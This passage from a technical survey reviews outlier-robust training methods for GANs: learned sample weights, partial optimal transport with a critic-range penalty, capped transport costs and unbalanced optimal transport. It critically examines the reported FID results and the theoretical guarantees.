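They do not analyse the cause, but the algorithm enforces both of its constraints within each batch, and the proportion of outliers varies more between small batches. With 5 per cent contamination, 24 per cent of batches of 28 contain no outliers, compared with 0.1 per cent of batches of 128. In such a batch, the algorithm can use the budget only by reducing the weight of clean images. Other batches contain too many outliers. In a batch of 28, giving two outliers a weight of 0 exceeds the budget, and the penalty then pushes the weights back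 towards equality. Batches under the budget do not offset this. With ideal weights and $\lambda=1000$, the penalty averages about 20 for batches of 28 and 9 for batches of 128, although it would be zero if computed over the whole dataset.

### Results on contaminated data

Balaji and colleagues ran their contaminated CIFAR-10 tests with two network designs, a plain convolutional one (DCGAN) and a ResNet, whose layers have shortcut connections. As the share of outliers rose, the ordinary WGAN's FID got worse, while the robust version's stayed roughly level, whether the outliers were digits or noise. In the sample grids for the digit mixture, the robust WGAN produced only photographs. Histograms of the learned weights showed a clear gap between photographs and digits, with the digits lower. The histograms are more direct evidence than FID that the weights caused the improvement.

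They also varied the budget, again with digits as the outliers. The last column shows the contamination fraction for which the formula gives each budget.

| $\rho$ | FID | Matching $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 34.7 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 31.9 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 29.9 | 17% |
| 0.15 | 30.2 | 23% |

Most of the improvement in FID is reached by $\rho=0.05$, and raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.15 worsens FID by only 0.3. Judged by FID alone, setting the budget too high does less harm than setting it too low.

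For the DomainNet sketches, Balaji and colleagues used the hinge loss with spectral normalisation, which limits the critic's slope by rescaling its layers. The samples shown from the robust GAN all look like sketches, while some of the ordinary GAN's do not. When they sorted the training images by weight, the non-sketches had the lowest weights. The evidence is only visual because there was no clean copy of the dataset to calculate an FID against.

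Other researchers have found smaller benefits. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023) contaminated Fashion-MNIST with 3,000 or 6,000 images with light and dark inverted, and used a classifier to count the normal images among 1,000 generated ones. The classifier made no errors on its test set.

| Inverted images in training | WGAN | WGAN with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
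| 3,000 | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| 6,000 | 89.0% | 89.7% |

With 1,000 images, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Their own method, which limits the range of the critic's scores, reached 98.2 and 97.5 per cent. The comparison may favour it, because they used a dedicated procedure to set its main parameter but took the weighted WGAN's setup from Balaji and colleagues. The weights helped more in a two-dimensional test, where the clean points lay on a line and 10 or 20 per cent of the data lay above it. The ordinary WGAN's output was badly distorted. With weights, the output mostly followed the line, though some points were still clearly wrong. A rerun of the original code for *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* also showed only a slight improvement in FID with 5 per cent noise.

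### Testing for dropped modes

A method that discards difficult samples might discard legitimate ones. To check, Balaji and colleagues trained the robust WGAN on clean data and compared FID:

| Dataset and network | WGAN | Robust, $\rho=0$ | Robust, $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DCGAN | 28.46 | 29.11 | 29.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 21.73 | 21.98 | 21.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 15.60 | 15.61 | 15.32 |

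They conclude that FID did not get worse and take this as a sign that no modes (distinct kinds of image) are missing. In the middle column, where $\rho=0$, the penalty should hold every weight near 1, so the result should match the plain WGAN, yet FID differs by as much as 0.65. Differences of that size are probably noise, and raising $\rho$ to 0.3 changes FID by even less. This suggests that no common kinds of image are missing. A budget of 0.3 is enough to discard 37.5 per cent of the data, but FID would very likely have risen if the weights had removed several of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes.

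The inference is much weaker for rare kinds of image. If a generator leaves out a group that makes up a share $q$ of the images, the average features shift by $q$ times the distance between the group's average and the average of the remaining images. FID squares that shift, and its covariance term also shrinks roughly as $q^2$ for small $q$. If losing a group of 10 per cent raised FID by 10 points, losing an equally distinctive group of 1 per cent would raise it by about 0.1, which is well within the noise. CIFAR-10 has no rare classes, and the CIFAR-100 generator is a poor test of whether whole classes disappear because it receives the desired class as an input.

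A conference reviewer of the paper by Balaji and colleagues worried that a face generator might drop groups with few examples in the training set, such as blond men. In response, Balaji and colleagues trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with different shares of men, and used a classifier to estimate the share of men in the generated images.

| Men in training data | Ordinary GAN | Robust GAN |
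|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.23% | 4.84% |
| 5% | 7.42% | 7.80% |
| 10% | 12.16% | 10.12% |
| 20% | 21.29% | 21.51% |

The response convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's rating. These figures show no consistent loss of men, but the 2 per cent row is weaker evidence than it seems. If the ordinary GAN really produced 2 per cent men, the classifier must have mislabelled about 3.3 per cent of the women as men. It would then report 3.3 per cent men even for a generator that produced none, and the robust GAN's 4.84 per cent is not far above that.

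Men's faces are also unlikely to be much harder to generate than women's, and the method lowers a sample's weight when it is hard to generate. The face experiment therefore does not address the reviewer's other example, a training set of 60 to 70 per cent MNIST digits and 30 to 40 per cent photographs of house numbers, which are harder to generate. If the house numbers made up 30 per cent of the data, a budget of 0.3 would be large enough to discard them entirely.

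Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can drop rare modes. They recommend inspecting the low-weight images to see what the generator has left out, and suggest that future work could use the weights to train additional generators on those images. Someone still has to decide which low-weight images belong, because a hard but legitimate image can have the same weight as an outlier. Gligić and Farahi base the weights on samples that someone has already checked instead of on difficulty.

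## Leaving a fixed fraction of the data unmatched

Balaji and colleagues need a third network because they limit how uneven the weights are. Limiting the share of data that transport may leave unmatched requires only one more term in the critic's loss. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2022) derived this term from partial optimal transport in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* and later extended the work in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*.

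### Removing, adding or moving mass

Partial transport relaxes the marginal constraints from equalities to inequalities. Each row of the plan sums to at most the mass of its data point, each column sums to at most the mass of its generated point, and the plan moves a total mass of $1-\varepsilon$. The partial distance $W^\varepsilon$ is the minimum transport cost over all such plans.

In the earlier example, the data points are 1, 2 and 9 and the generated points are 1, 3 and 4, each with a third of the mass. With $\varepsilon=1/3$, the optimal plan sends 1 to 1 and 2 to 3, and leaves out the data point 9 and the generated point 4. The total distance, weighted by mass, is $(0+1)/3=1/3$, compared with 2 for ordinary transport.

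*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* proves that three other problems have the same answer. All three end with ordinary transport, but first they change the distributions:

| Change before transport | Data | Generated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove mass $\varepsilon$ from each side | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1/3 |
| Add mass $\varepsilon$ to each side | 1, 2, 9, 4 | 1, 3, 4, 9 | 1/3 |
| Move mass $\varepsilon$ of the data | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1/3 |

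Adding mass works because a stray point no longer has to travel once the other side has a copy of it. The last row lets the data change to any distribution within total variation distance $\varepsilon$, so $W^\varepsilon$ is zero whenever the two distributions are already that close. (The 2022 paper divides the cost by the mass moved, which would make it 1/2 here.)

Minimising total variation directly would not work, because the total variation distance between a finite sample and any smooth distribution is 1, even if the sample came from that distribution. Partial transport can discard a few samples, wherever they lie, and the small gaps between the remaining samples and the distribution they came from add little to the partial transport distance.

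For small datasets, ordinary transport software can compute the partial distance. The user adds a dummy point with mass $\varepsilon$ to each side, sets the distance from every original point to the dummy on the other side to zero, and forbids transport between the two dummies. This method does not suit a GAN because the critic relies on the ordinary distance between images.

### The penalty on the critic's range

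For GANs, the useful result is a new dual form. Nietert and colleagues proved that, up to the same normalisation,

$$W^\varepsilon(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\varphi\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb E_\mu[\varphi]-\mathbb E_\nu[\varphi]-\varepsilon\,(\max\varphi-\min\varphi).$$

This is the WGAN objective minus $\varepsilon$ times the critic's range, the gap between its highest and lowest scores.

The proof starts from the version that adds mass. Let $\alpha$ be the mass added to the data and $\beta$ the mass added to the generated side. By ordinary duality, the transport cost after these additions is the largest value, over all critics $\varphi$, of

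$$\mathbb E_\mu[\varphi]-\mathbb E_\nu[\varphi]+\int\varphi\,d\alpha-\int\varphi\,d\beta.$$

The additions should make this as small as possible. For a fixed critic, the best choice puts all of $\alpha$ where the score is lowest and all of $\beta$ where it is highest, which contributes the range penalty $\varepsilon\min\varphi-\varepsilon\max\varphi$.

This argument is still incomplete because it fixes the critic before choosing the additions, while the definition of $W^\varepsilon$ chooses the additions first. Fixing the critic first can never give a larger value, so the formula is a lower bound on $W^\varepsilon$. If the space of possible samples is compact, as it is for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a minimax theorem shows that the two orders give the same value. For unbounded spaces, *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* instead applies ordinary duality to the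 dummy-point problem.

One optimal critic in the example equals 1 up to $x=2$, falls to 0 at 3, stays at 0 until 4, then rises to 1 at 5 and stays there. It averages 1 over the data and 1/3 over the generated points, and its range is 1. The objective is $1-\tfrac13-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$, as expected. This critic gives the data point at 9 a score of 1, whereas the ordinary critic $|x-3|$ gives it 6.

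### Why the best critic is flat over outliers

Suppose that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data scores above some level $c$. Capping the critic's scores at $c$ lowers the data average by less than $\varepsilon(\max\varphi-c)$ and shrinks the penalty by exactly $\varepsilon(\max\varphi-c)$. The average over generated samples can only fall, which also helps the critic, so the objective rises. The best critic therefore gives its highest score to at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, and a sharp peak over a few distant outliers no longer raises the objective.

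Nietert and colleagues also proved that any data point the optimal partial plan leaves out has the highest score, and any generated sample it leaves out has the lowest. The converse is not true, so a top score alone does not identify an outlier. In the example, all three data points share the top score, but only the 9 goes unmatched.

The dual has another form that makes the link to trimming explicit. Trimming is an older robust technique that drops the samples with the largest losses at each step. If both sides have $n$ points and $\varepsilon n$ is a whole number, the partial distance is the largest value over all critics of

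$$\frac1n\sum_{\substack{\text{data without the}\\ \varepsilon n\text{ highest scores}}}\varphi(x)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\substack{\text{generated without the}\\ \varepsilon n\text{ lowest scores}}}\varphi(y).$$

For a given critic, the range penalty subtracts at least as much as trimming does, because it counts each of the $\varepsilon n$ dropped samples at the maximum score. The two amounts are equal when all of those samples have the maximum score, as they do for a critic that is optimal under the range penalty.

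### The loss for a GAN

When Nietert and colleagues train a GAN, they let only the data side drop mass, because the generator should not produce outliers of its own. This is equivalent to giving each training sample a weight between 0 and $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, with an average of 1. For a fixed critic, the best weights are 0 for the highest-scoring fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data and $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ for the rest. With Balaji and colleagues' budget, the best weight instead falls gradually as the score rises.

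The one-sided distance has the dual form

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,W^\varepsilon(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G)=\max_{D\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb E_{p_{\text{data}}}[D]-(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E_{p_G}[D]-\varepsilon\max_x D(x).$$

(The extended version prints the last term with a plus sign, both in the main text and in Appendix A. That must be a misprint, since adding a constant to every score would then raise the objective without limit. With the minus sign, a constant cancels out. The 2022 paper has the minus sign in its main formula and its code, though not in its appendix.)

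In an existing WGAN, the change takes one line. If `real` and `fake` hold the critic's scores for a batch, the old and new objectives are:

```python
score = real.mean() - fake.mean()                                # WGAN
score = real.mean() - (1 - eps) * fake.mean() - eps * real.max()  # robust
```

The new term acts only on the highest-scoring training image in each batch. In a batch of 64 with $\varepsilon=0.25$, the averaging term raises every real image's score with weight 1/64, while the new term lowers the top image's score with weight 1/4. Once that image's score drops below the next highest, the new term lowers the next image's score instead. The two terms balance when about 16 images share the top score, since $16/64=0.25$. The generator's update changes only by the factor $1-\varepsilon$, so the objective protects the generator from outliers through the critic.

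The theory assumes a strict limit on the critic's slope, whereas WGAN-GP uses a gradient penalty. Nietert and colleagues showed that the dual still holds with any convex penalty on the critic. The gradient penalty may not be convex, in which case the dual gives only a lower bound. Nietert and colleagues also have no guarantee that training converges.

### Choosing the fraction

Setting $\varepsilon$ slightly above the true contamination fraction is safer than setting it equal. In the running example, 5 per cent of the data is at 100 and the generator already produces $N(0,1)$. The slope of the critic $D(x)=\min(x,100)$ would move every generated sample towards the outliers. This critic averages about 5 over the data and 0 over the generated samples, so its objective is about $5-100\varepsilon$. A constant critic, which moves nothing, has an objective of 0. The two are therefore about equal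 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the constant critic has the higher objective when $\varepsilon$ is slightly larger.

| $\varepsilon$ | Objective of the sloping critic | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2 | The sloping critic is better, so training pulls the generator towards 100 |
| 0.05 | 0 | The two critics tie |
| 0.07 | −2 | The constant critic is better, so the generator stays put |

With $\varepsilon=0.07$, every optimal critic is flat across the clean data. Nietert and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ above the true contamination fraction in all their image experiments, using 0.25 for 20 per cent contamination and 0.07 for 5 per cent. With this margin, transport may also discard some clean data.

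When the fraction is unknown, Nietert and colleagues suggest computing the partial transport cost for many trial values of $\varepsilon$ and looking for a bend in the resulting curve. Suppose 95 per cent of the data is at 0, 5 per cent is at 100 and every generated sample is at 1. The cost is 5.9 at a trial value of 0. It falls by 0.99 for each percentage point of data dropped until it reaches 0.95 at 5 per cent, then by only 0.01 per point. Nietert and colleagues proved that the bend is exactly at the true fraction if the outliers are farther from the clean samples than any two clean samples are from each other. If both distributions contain outliers, the two groups of outliers must also be that far apart. Under the same condition, the partial distance with the correct $\varepsilon$ equals the ordinary distance between the clean distributions.

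Few image collections would satisfy that condition. In pixel values, a dark photograph and a bright one can easily be farther from each other than either is from an image of pure noise. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work on data that violates it. The theorem is also about two fixed distributions, but a GAN's generator changes with each trial value.

*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* gives a guarantee that also covers closer outliers. It proves that choosing whichever distribution in a family has the smallest partial distance to the data achieves the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor. For distributions in $d$ dimensions whose standard deviation is at most $\sigma$ in every direction, that error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ with unlimited data. The guarantee requires every distribution in the family to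 change little when a small fraction of its probability mass is removed, a restriction that nobody imposes on image generators.

### Results on images

The first two image tests provide only visual evidence. Nietert and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on a mixture of 80 per cent MNIST digits and 20 per cent uniform random noise, for 125,000 batches of 64 images. They also trained StyleGAN 2, a much stronger generator of faces, on 80 per cent celebrity portraits and 20 per cent MNIST digits, for 100,000 batches of 32. In both tests, the generator produced outliers when trained with the standard loss and mostly avoided them when trained with the modified loss. The researchers left every other setting at its default and did not select the samples by hand. The StyleGAN 2 result is more informative because that generator has extra regularisation that the theory does not cover.

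They also compared three robust methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, after adding 2,632 images of uniform noise to the 50,000 originals. The first was Balaji and colleagues' weighted network, and the control was the same network with its weights switched off. The second added the range penalty to that network. The third, by Staerman and colleagues (2021), replaces averages in the WGAN objective with medians.

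| Method | 20,000 batches | 60,000 batches | 100,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range penalty, $\varepsilon=0.07$ | 38.61 | 22.08 | 18.87 |
| Control | 59.19 | 39.08 | 31.40 |
| Learned weights (Balaji) | 60.92 | 35.49 | 30.44 |
| Medians (Staerman) | 58.19 | 49.64 | 40.81 |

The first two rows give the most reliable comparison because they use the same networks. The range penalty lowered the final FID by 12.5 points, while the learned weights lowered it by 1. The median-based method came last, but *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* attributes part of its poor result to a different architecture and notes that separating the effects of the various settings would take a more detailed study. The weighted GAN ran with its published settings and got a lower FID than Balaji and colleagues had reported, so the rerun does not seem to have put it at a disadvantage.

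It is unclear how much of the 12.5-point gap comes from ignoring noise. The range penalty also restrains the critic in general, which might improve training on any dataset, and the gap was already 20 points after 20,000 batches. The comparison has no run on clean photographs, which would separate the two explanations. It also lacks a measure of variation between runs, and choosing $\varepsilon=0.07$ required knowing roughly how much noise the dataset contained.

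### Capping the transport cost

Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues (2021), in an earlier paper also titled *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, argued against fixing the fraction. If transport may ignore a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, every model within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the data has a transport distance of zero, so even unlimited data cannot show which model is right. They therefore allowed any amount of data to move to a new location before transport, but added a penalty of $2\lambda$ per unit of mass moved.

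They proved that this is the same as ordinary transport with a capped cost,

$$c_\lambda(x,y)=\min\{c(x,y),\,2\lambda\}.$$

When the transport cost between two points exceeds $2\lambda$, relocating the mass instead gives a lower cost. In the example with three points on each side and a cap of 2, the cost of moving mass from 9 to 4 falls from 5 to 2, and the total falls from 2 to 1. A data point is an outlier if all of its mass moves at the capped cost.

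The next table gives each distance in the running example for a generator that produces 100 with probability $w$ and otherwise draws from $N(0,1)$. Both partial distances use $\varepsilon=0.05$.

| $w$ | Wasserstein | Partial, both sides | Partial, data side only | Cost capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 15 | 10 | 14.7 | 1.5 |

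The two-sided distance is still zero when the generator produces twice as many outliers as the data contain, which is a good reason to use the one-sided version in a GAN. Both partial distances are also zero for a generator that copies the outliers exactly, the same weakness that learned weights have. The capped cost does distinguish the generators, but it is lowest for the one that copies. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* proves that the capped distance is a true metric, so it is zero only when the generator matches the observed distribution exactly. The property that makes the model identifiable therefore also makes the contaminated distribution the unique optimum again for a flexible generator.

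The cap can still keep such a generator from copying outliers during training. When a generated sample is more than $2\lambda$ from an outlier, moving it slightly closer does not lower the objective, so training does not move the sample toward it. A generator that starts near the clean data may therefore never reach the lower objective value it would get by copying the outliers.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the capped cost by estimating a mean with a generator that only shifts Gaussian noise. They used 1,000 samples in five dimensions, 20 per cent of them from a second Gaussian, and averaged the errors over 30 runs. The sample-mean column is theoretical and was added here for comparison.

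| Distance between the two means | Sample mean | Jensen-Shannon GAN | Capped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The capped cost was clearly better once the outliers were more than a fraction of a unit away. Its error peaked at 2.2 units and then fell, because more distant outliers are easier to recognise. GANs based on two other f-divergences performed about as poorly as the Jensen-Shannon one. These results do not rule out f-GANs in general. Some that Wu and colleagues tested did far better at a similar distance, though with 50 times as many samples.

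A wide range of $\lambda$ worked well when the outliers were far from the clean data, but a good value was harder to find when they were close. If a clean dataset is available, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest drawing two samples from it, transporting one to the other, and setting $2\lambda$ to the 99th percentile of the costs between matched points, so that any point that travels farther than clean data normally would is suspect.

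They used this rule to search for outliers among 10,000 MNIST images, of which 8,000 were digits 0 to 4 and 2,000 were digits 5 to 9. With 10,000 other clean digits as a reference, the faster of their two solvers classified 89.7 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 81.9 per cent for the best competing detector. But labelling every image clean would score 80 per cent. The method missed 950 of the outliers, including 309 nines, which they suggest resemble fours.

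With 200 samples, estimating the mean took 35 seconds with the capped cost, compared with more than two hours with the version of Balaji and colleagues' method that solves for one weight per sample. However, *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* leaves the capped cost out of its CIFAR-10 comparison because it does not appear to scale to high-dimensional images. The training algorithm has no critic network. It stores one number for every training sample and computes the cost between each generated sample and every training sample. With 50,000 photographs, that means 50,000 comparisons for every generated image.

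### Limiting the critic's range

*Inference via robust optimal transportation* removes this obstacle by deriving a dual form that a critic network can approximate:

$$\max_{D}\;\mathbb E_{p_{\text{data}}}[D]-\mathbb E_{p_G}[D]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\ \text{1-Lipschitz},\;\;\max D-\min D\le2\lambda.$$

The capped distance $\min\{\|x-y\|,2\lambda\}$ is a valid distance, so ordinary duality applies to it. A critic whose scores at any two points differ by at most the capped distance between them has a slope of at most 1 and a range of at most $2\lambda$.

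Nietert and colleagues penalize the critic's range, whereas this method caps it, so replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with outliers can change the objective by at most $2\lambda\varepsilon$. In a two-dimensional illustration with $\lambda=3$, moving 20 per cent of one sample far away raised the ordinary Wasserstein distance from 3.0 to 5.3, but the capped one only from 2.9 to 3.3. This method did better than learned weights in the Fashion-MNIST comparison.

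A large $\lambda$ brings back the Wasserstein distance's sensitivity to outliers, since that distance is the limit as $\lambda$ grows. A small $\lambda$ makes all distant points look equally far away, including clean data that the generator has not reached yet. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* chooses $\lambda$ from the data using concentration inequalities, which bound how far a distance computed from a finite sample is likely to be from its true value. The paper criticises Nietert and colleagues for giving no method of selecting $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ can be selected from the bend in the partial transport cost, although this method is proved to work only for distant outliers.

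$\varepsilon$ may be easier to set than the distance cap. A user can estimate it by counting the outliers in a random sample of the training images. If 20 of 400 are outliers, the estimate is 5 per cent, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. There is no comparable way to judge a distance between images by eye. The distance cap imposed by a range limit also depends on the critic's slope. If a loosely enforced gradient penalty lets the slope reach 2, a range of $2\lambda$ caps the distance at only $\lambda$. The range penalty does not have this problem, because doubling every score doubles all of its terms.

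## Paying a penalty to leave data unmatched

Partial transport fixes how much mass goes unmatched. Unbalanced optimal transport sets a price for unmatched mass instead, and the optimal plan determines the amount. Given two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, it looks for the plan $\pi$, of any total mass, that minimises

$$\int c\,d\pi\;+\;D_{\Psi_1}(\pi_{\text{row}}\|\mu)\;+\;D_{\Psi_2}(\pi_{\text{col}}\|\nu).$$

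Here $c(x,y)$ is the transport cost from $x$ to $y$, and $\pi_{\text{row}}$ and $\pi_{\text{col}}$ are the plan's row and column totals. Each $D_\Psi$ is an f-divergence, extended to totals that need not sum to 1. It penalises the plan for moving more or less mass than a point holds. Ordinary transport is the special case in which the penalty for any mismatch is infinite.

In the earlier example, the data points are at 1, 2 and 9 and the generated points are at 1, 3 and 4. Suppose each unit of unmatched mass on either side adds a penalty of 1. Moving mass from 9 to 4 has a transport cost of 5 per unit, while leaving both points unmatched adds a penalty of 2, so the plan leaves them unmatched. Moving mass from 2 to 3 has a transport cost of only 1, which is less than 2, so the plan still matches those points. The result is the same as with a transport cost capped at 2.

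A KL penalty, with $\Psi(s)=s\log s-s+1$, is more gradual. The table gives the share of each data point's mass that the best plan moves.

| Penalty | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary transport) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 1 per unit unmatched | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| KL | 100% | 69% | 3% | 0.85 |

KL never drops a point completely. It also discounts the clean point at 2, because moving that mass costs something too.

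### Two linked discriminators

The dual form has one potential for each side:

$$\max_{u(x)+v(y)\le c(x,y)}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[-\Psi_1^*(-u(x))]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}[-\Psi_2^*(-v(y))],$$

where $\Psi^*$ is the convex conjugate, as in f-GANs. Balaji and colleagues first tried to train a GAN this way, using a $\chi^2$ penalty. One discriminator scored real images and another scored generated ones, and an extra loss term was meant to enforce the constraint on pairs of images. On CIFAR-10 they reported "severe instability". The loss curve stayed flat and the generator produced noise, even after they had tried many hyperparameter settings. They blamed this partly on having two discriminators.

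A simpler explanation may be a sign error in their printed loss, which alone could have caused the failure if the code matched the formula. The constraint term penalises pairs that satisfy the constraint, so the best discriminators give every image the maximum score, and the generator gains only by moving away from the real images. The second discriminator was also avoidable, because when $c$ is the ordinary distance, the best $u$ is $-v$ for some 1-Lipschitz $v$, as in a WGAN.

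*Scalable Unbalanced Optimal Transport using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yang and Uhler, 2018) describes an earlier GAN version with three networks. One moves each source sample, another gives it a scaling factor, and an adversary compares the moved and rescaled samples with the target. Yang and Uhler wanted to model populations that change over time, such as dividing cells, and did not test outliers. In one experiment, some handwritten digits were more common in the target than in the source, and the scaling factors roughly matched each digit's change in frequency. Unbalanced transport can therefore reweight legitimate groups as well as outliers.

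### Turning one potential into a generator

Choi, Choi and Kang (2023), in *Generative Modeling through the Semi-dual Formulation of Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, found a form that trains well with two networks. Their model, UOTM, uses the transport map as a generator that takes noise directly to data. Here $\mu$ is Gaussian noise with the same dimension as an image, and $\nu$ is the observed distribution. The cost is $c(x,y)=\tau\|x-y\|^2$, so a larger $\tau$ raises the transport cost relative to the penalties.

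To derive the loss, hold $v$ fixed. The dual objective never falls as $u$ rises, so the best $u$ is the largest that the constraint allows:

$$u(x)=\min_y\,[c(x,y)-v(y)].$$

Substituting this removes both $u$ and the constraint, and gives the semi-dual form. Searching every possible image for the minimum is impractical, so a network $T$ learns to output the minimising image. Then $u(x)\approx c(x,T(x))-v(T(x))$. With the sign reversed to turn the maximisation into a minimisation, the two losses are

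$$L_v=\mathbb E_x\big[\Psi_1^*\big(v(T(x))-c(x,T(x))\big)\big]+\mathbb E_y\big[\Psi_2^*(-v(y))\big],$$

$$L_T=\mathbb E_x\big[c(x,T(x))-v(T(x))\big].$$

Each training step starts with a batch of noise and a batch of real images. $T$ also receives a second noise input, so that it can map one $x$ to several images. The algorithm updates the potential $v$ with a gradient step to lower the sum of $L_v$ and a penalty on the size of $v$'s gradient at real images. It then draws new noise and updates $T$ to lower $L_T$.

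Setting $\Psi^*(t)=t$ gives an ordinary transport model, OTM, which was the main baseline. Choi, Choi and Kang (2023) point out in *Analyzing and Improving Optimal-Transport-based Adversarial Networks* that also removing the cost and limiting the slope of $v$ gives the WGAN.

### How the conjugate shrinks an outlier's gradient

For a real image $y$, gradient descent with learning rate $\gamma$ changes the potential's parameters by

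$$\gamma\,\Psi_2^{*\prime}(-v(y))\,\nabla v(y).$$

This raises $v(y)$, and the derivative of the conjugate weights the image. For KL the conjugate is $e^t-1$, so the weight is $e^{-v(y)}$.

| Potential $v(y)$ | Ordinary transport | KL | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The $\chi^2$ weight falls in a straight line and stops at zero, like the ideal learned weights under a $\chi^2$ budget.

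If the generator never produces a particular outlier, real-data updates keep raising that outlier's potential, and no generated samples nearby push it back down. These updates keep their full weight in ordinary transport, but under KL they weaken as the potential rises. The outlier can attract noise away from the clean data only if its potential exceeds theirs by the extra transport cost. If that extra cost is 3, the outlier's weight by then is a twentieth of a clean sample's.

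But the weight depends only on the potential, so an outlier with a low potential gets a larger weight than a typical clean image. Choi and colleagues propose that this mechanism explains why training is stable, since real images with a low potential produce the largest updates to the potential function.

### Tests with 1 per cent outliers

For their main contamination test, Choi and colleagues added 500 MNIST digits to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. About 0.2 per cent of UOTM's output looked like digits, compared with 1 per cent of the training data. They also computed FID on only the generated images that looked like photographs:

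| Model | Clean training data | With 1% digits |
|---|---|---|
| OTM | 7.68 | 13.82 |
| UOTM | 2.97 | 4.56 |

This FID excludes the digits, so it measures how much the outliers damaged the other images. The damage was smaller for UOTM than for OTM. The paper does not report the share of digits for OTM, and it includes no tests of partial transport or learned weights on the same data.

The result also depends on UOTM's cost function, which measures an image's distance from noise, not from the clean data. The noise centres on mid-grey, so images with very dark or very bright pixels have a higher cost. By a rough calculation from average pixel values, the cost of a digit on a black background is about 2 units higher than that of a typical photograph at $\tau=0.001$. An ideal KL solution would then reduce the digits' share from 1 per cent to between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, close to the observed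 figure. But a plain grey image has a lower cost than a typical photograph, so the same solution would produce grey outliers more often than they occur in the data.

Their one-dimensional test raises a similar problem. The data were 99 per cent from a Gaussian centred at 1 and 1 per cent from one centred at −1, and the noise was $N(0,1)$. OTM, which is trained to fit both groups, produced samples that belonged to neither, whereas UOTM mostly produced clean data. The exact solution would still produce outliers, because half of the noise lies below 0 and the part near −1 is closer to the outliers than to the clean data. If each group is simplified to a single point, an ideal UOTM generator produces about 4 per cent outliers at $\tau=0.1$ and 1.4 per cent at $\tau=0.02$, two values that Choi and colleagues used in another one-dimensional test. UOTM's success here therefore probably comes from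 how it trains, not from the minimum of its objective.

*Experts-Guided Unbalanced Optimal Transport for ISP Learning from Unpaired and/or Paired Data* (Perevozchikov, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) later applied the loss to photo collections with naturally occurring outliers, including blurred and over-exposed pictures. It trains networks to turn raw camera readings into finished photographs. The method outperformed plain UOTM, but it also adds three specialised discriminators, so its improvement over other GANs may not come from ignoring outliers.

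### Penalty strength on clean data

Any penalty that lets transport skip outliers also lets it skip clean data. Choi and colleagues show that if the best plan matches $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\nu$ in place of the original distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, the divergence of $\tilde\mu$ from $\mu$ plus that of $\tilde\nu$ from $\nu$ is at most $\tau W_2^2$. Here $W_2^2$ is the ordinary transport cost between noise and data with squared distances. Matching everything gives a total of $\tau W_2^2$ with no penalty, so the best plan's penalties cannot exceed that amount. A smaller $\tau$ therefore forces a closer match, including to any outliers. For CIFAR-10 with $\tau=0.001$, the limit is roughly 3. Under KL, the penalty for leaving all the mass unmatched is only 2, so the bound provides no useful guarantee at this setting.

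In practice, $\tau$ has to stay within a narrow range. On clean CIFAR-10, FID was 5 or lower for values from 0.0005 to 0.002, but at least 20 at 0.0001 and at 0.005. When $\tau was too large, the generated images stayed too close to their input noise and looked noisy. When it was too small, the generator produced repetitive images, which the bound does not predict. Choi and colleagues suggest that the cost prevents mode collapse by tying each image to its own noise vector, which spreads the images out.

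Within that range, relaxing the marginal constraint did not worsen FID. UOTM scored 2.97, far better than OTM's 7.68 with the same network, and 6.36 on larger celebrity portraits. Relaxing the constraint for the data but keeping it for the noise gave an FID of 7.53, almost as high as OTM's. This suggests that most of the gain came from easier training rather than discarding difficult images. The gap also depends on tuning. In the follow-up, Choi and colleagues report 4.3 for OTM, 4.5 for a WGAN with gradient penalty, and 2.7 for UOTM with a different conjugate.

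The follow-up also gradually strengthens the penalties during training, which lowered FID to 2.51 on CIFAR-10 and 5.99 on the portraits. Multiplying both penalties by $\alpha$ has the same effect on the best plan as dividing $\tau$ by $\alpha$, so the schedule moves the solution back towards ordinary transport. That helps on clean data, but on contaminated data it would also raise the penalty for leaving outliers unmatched.

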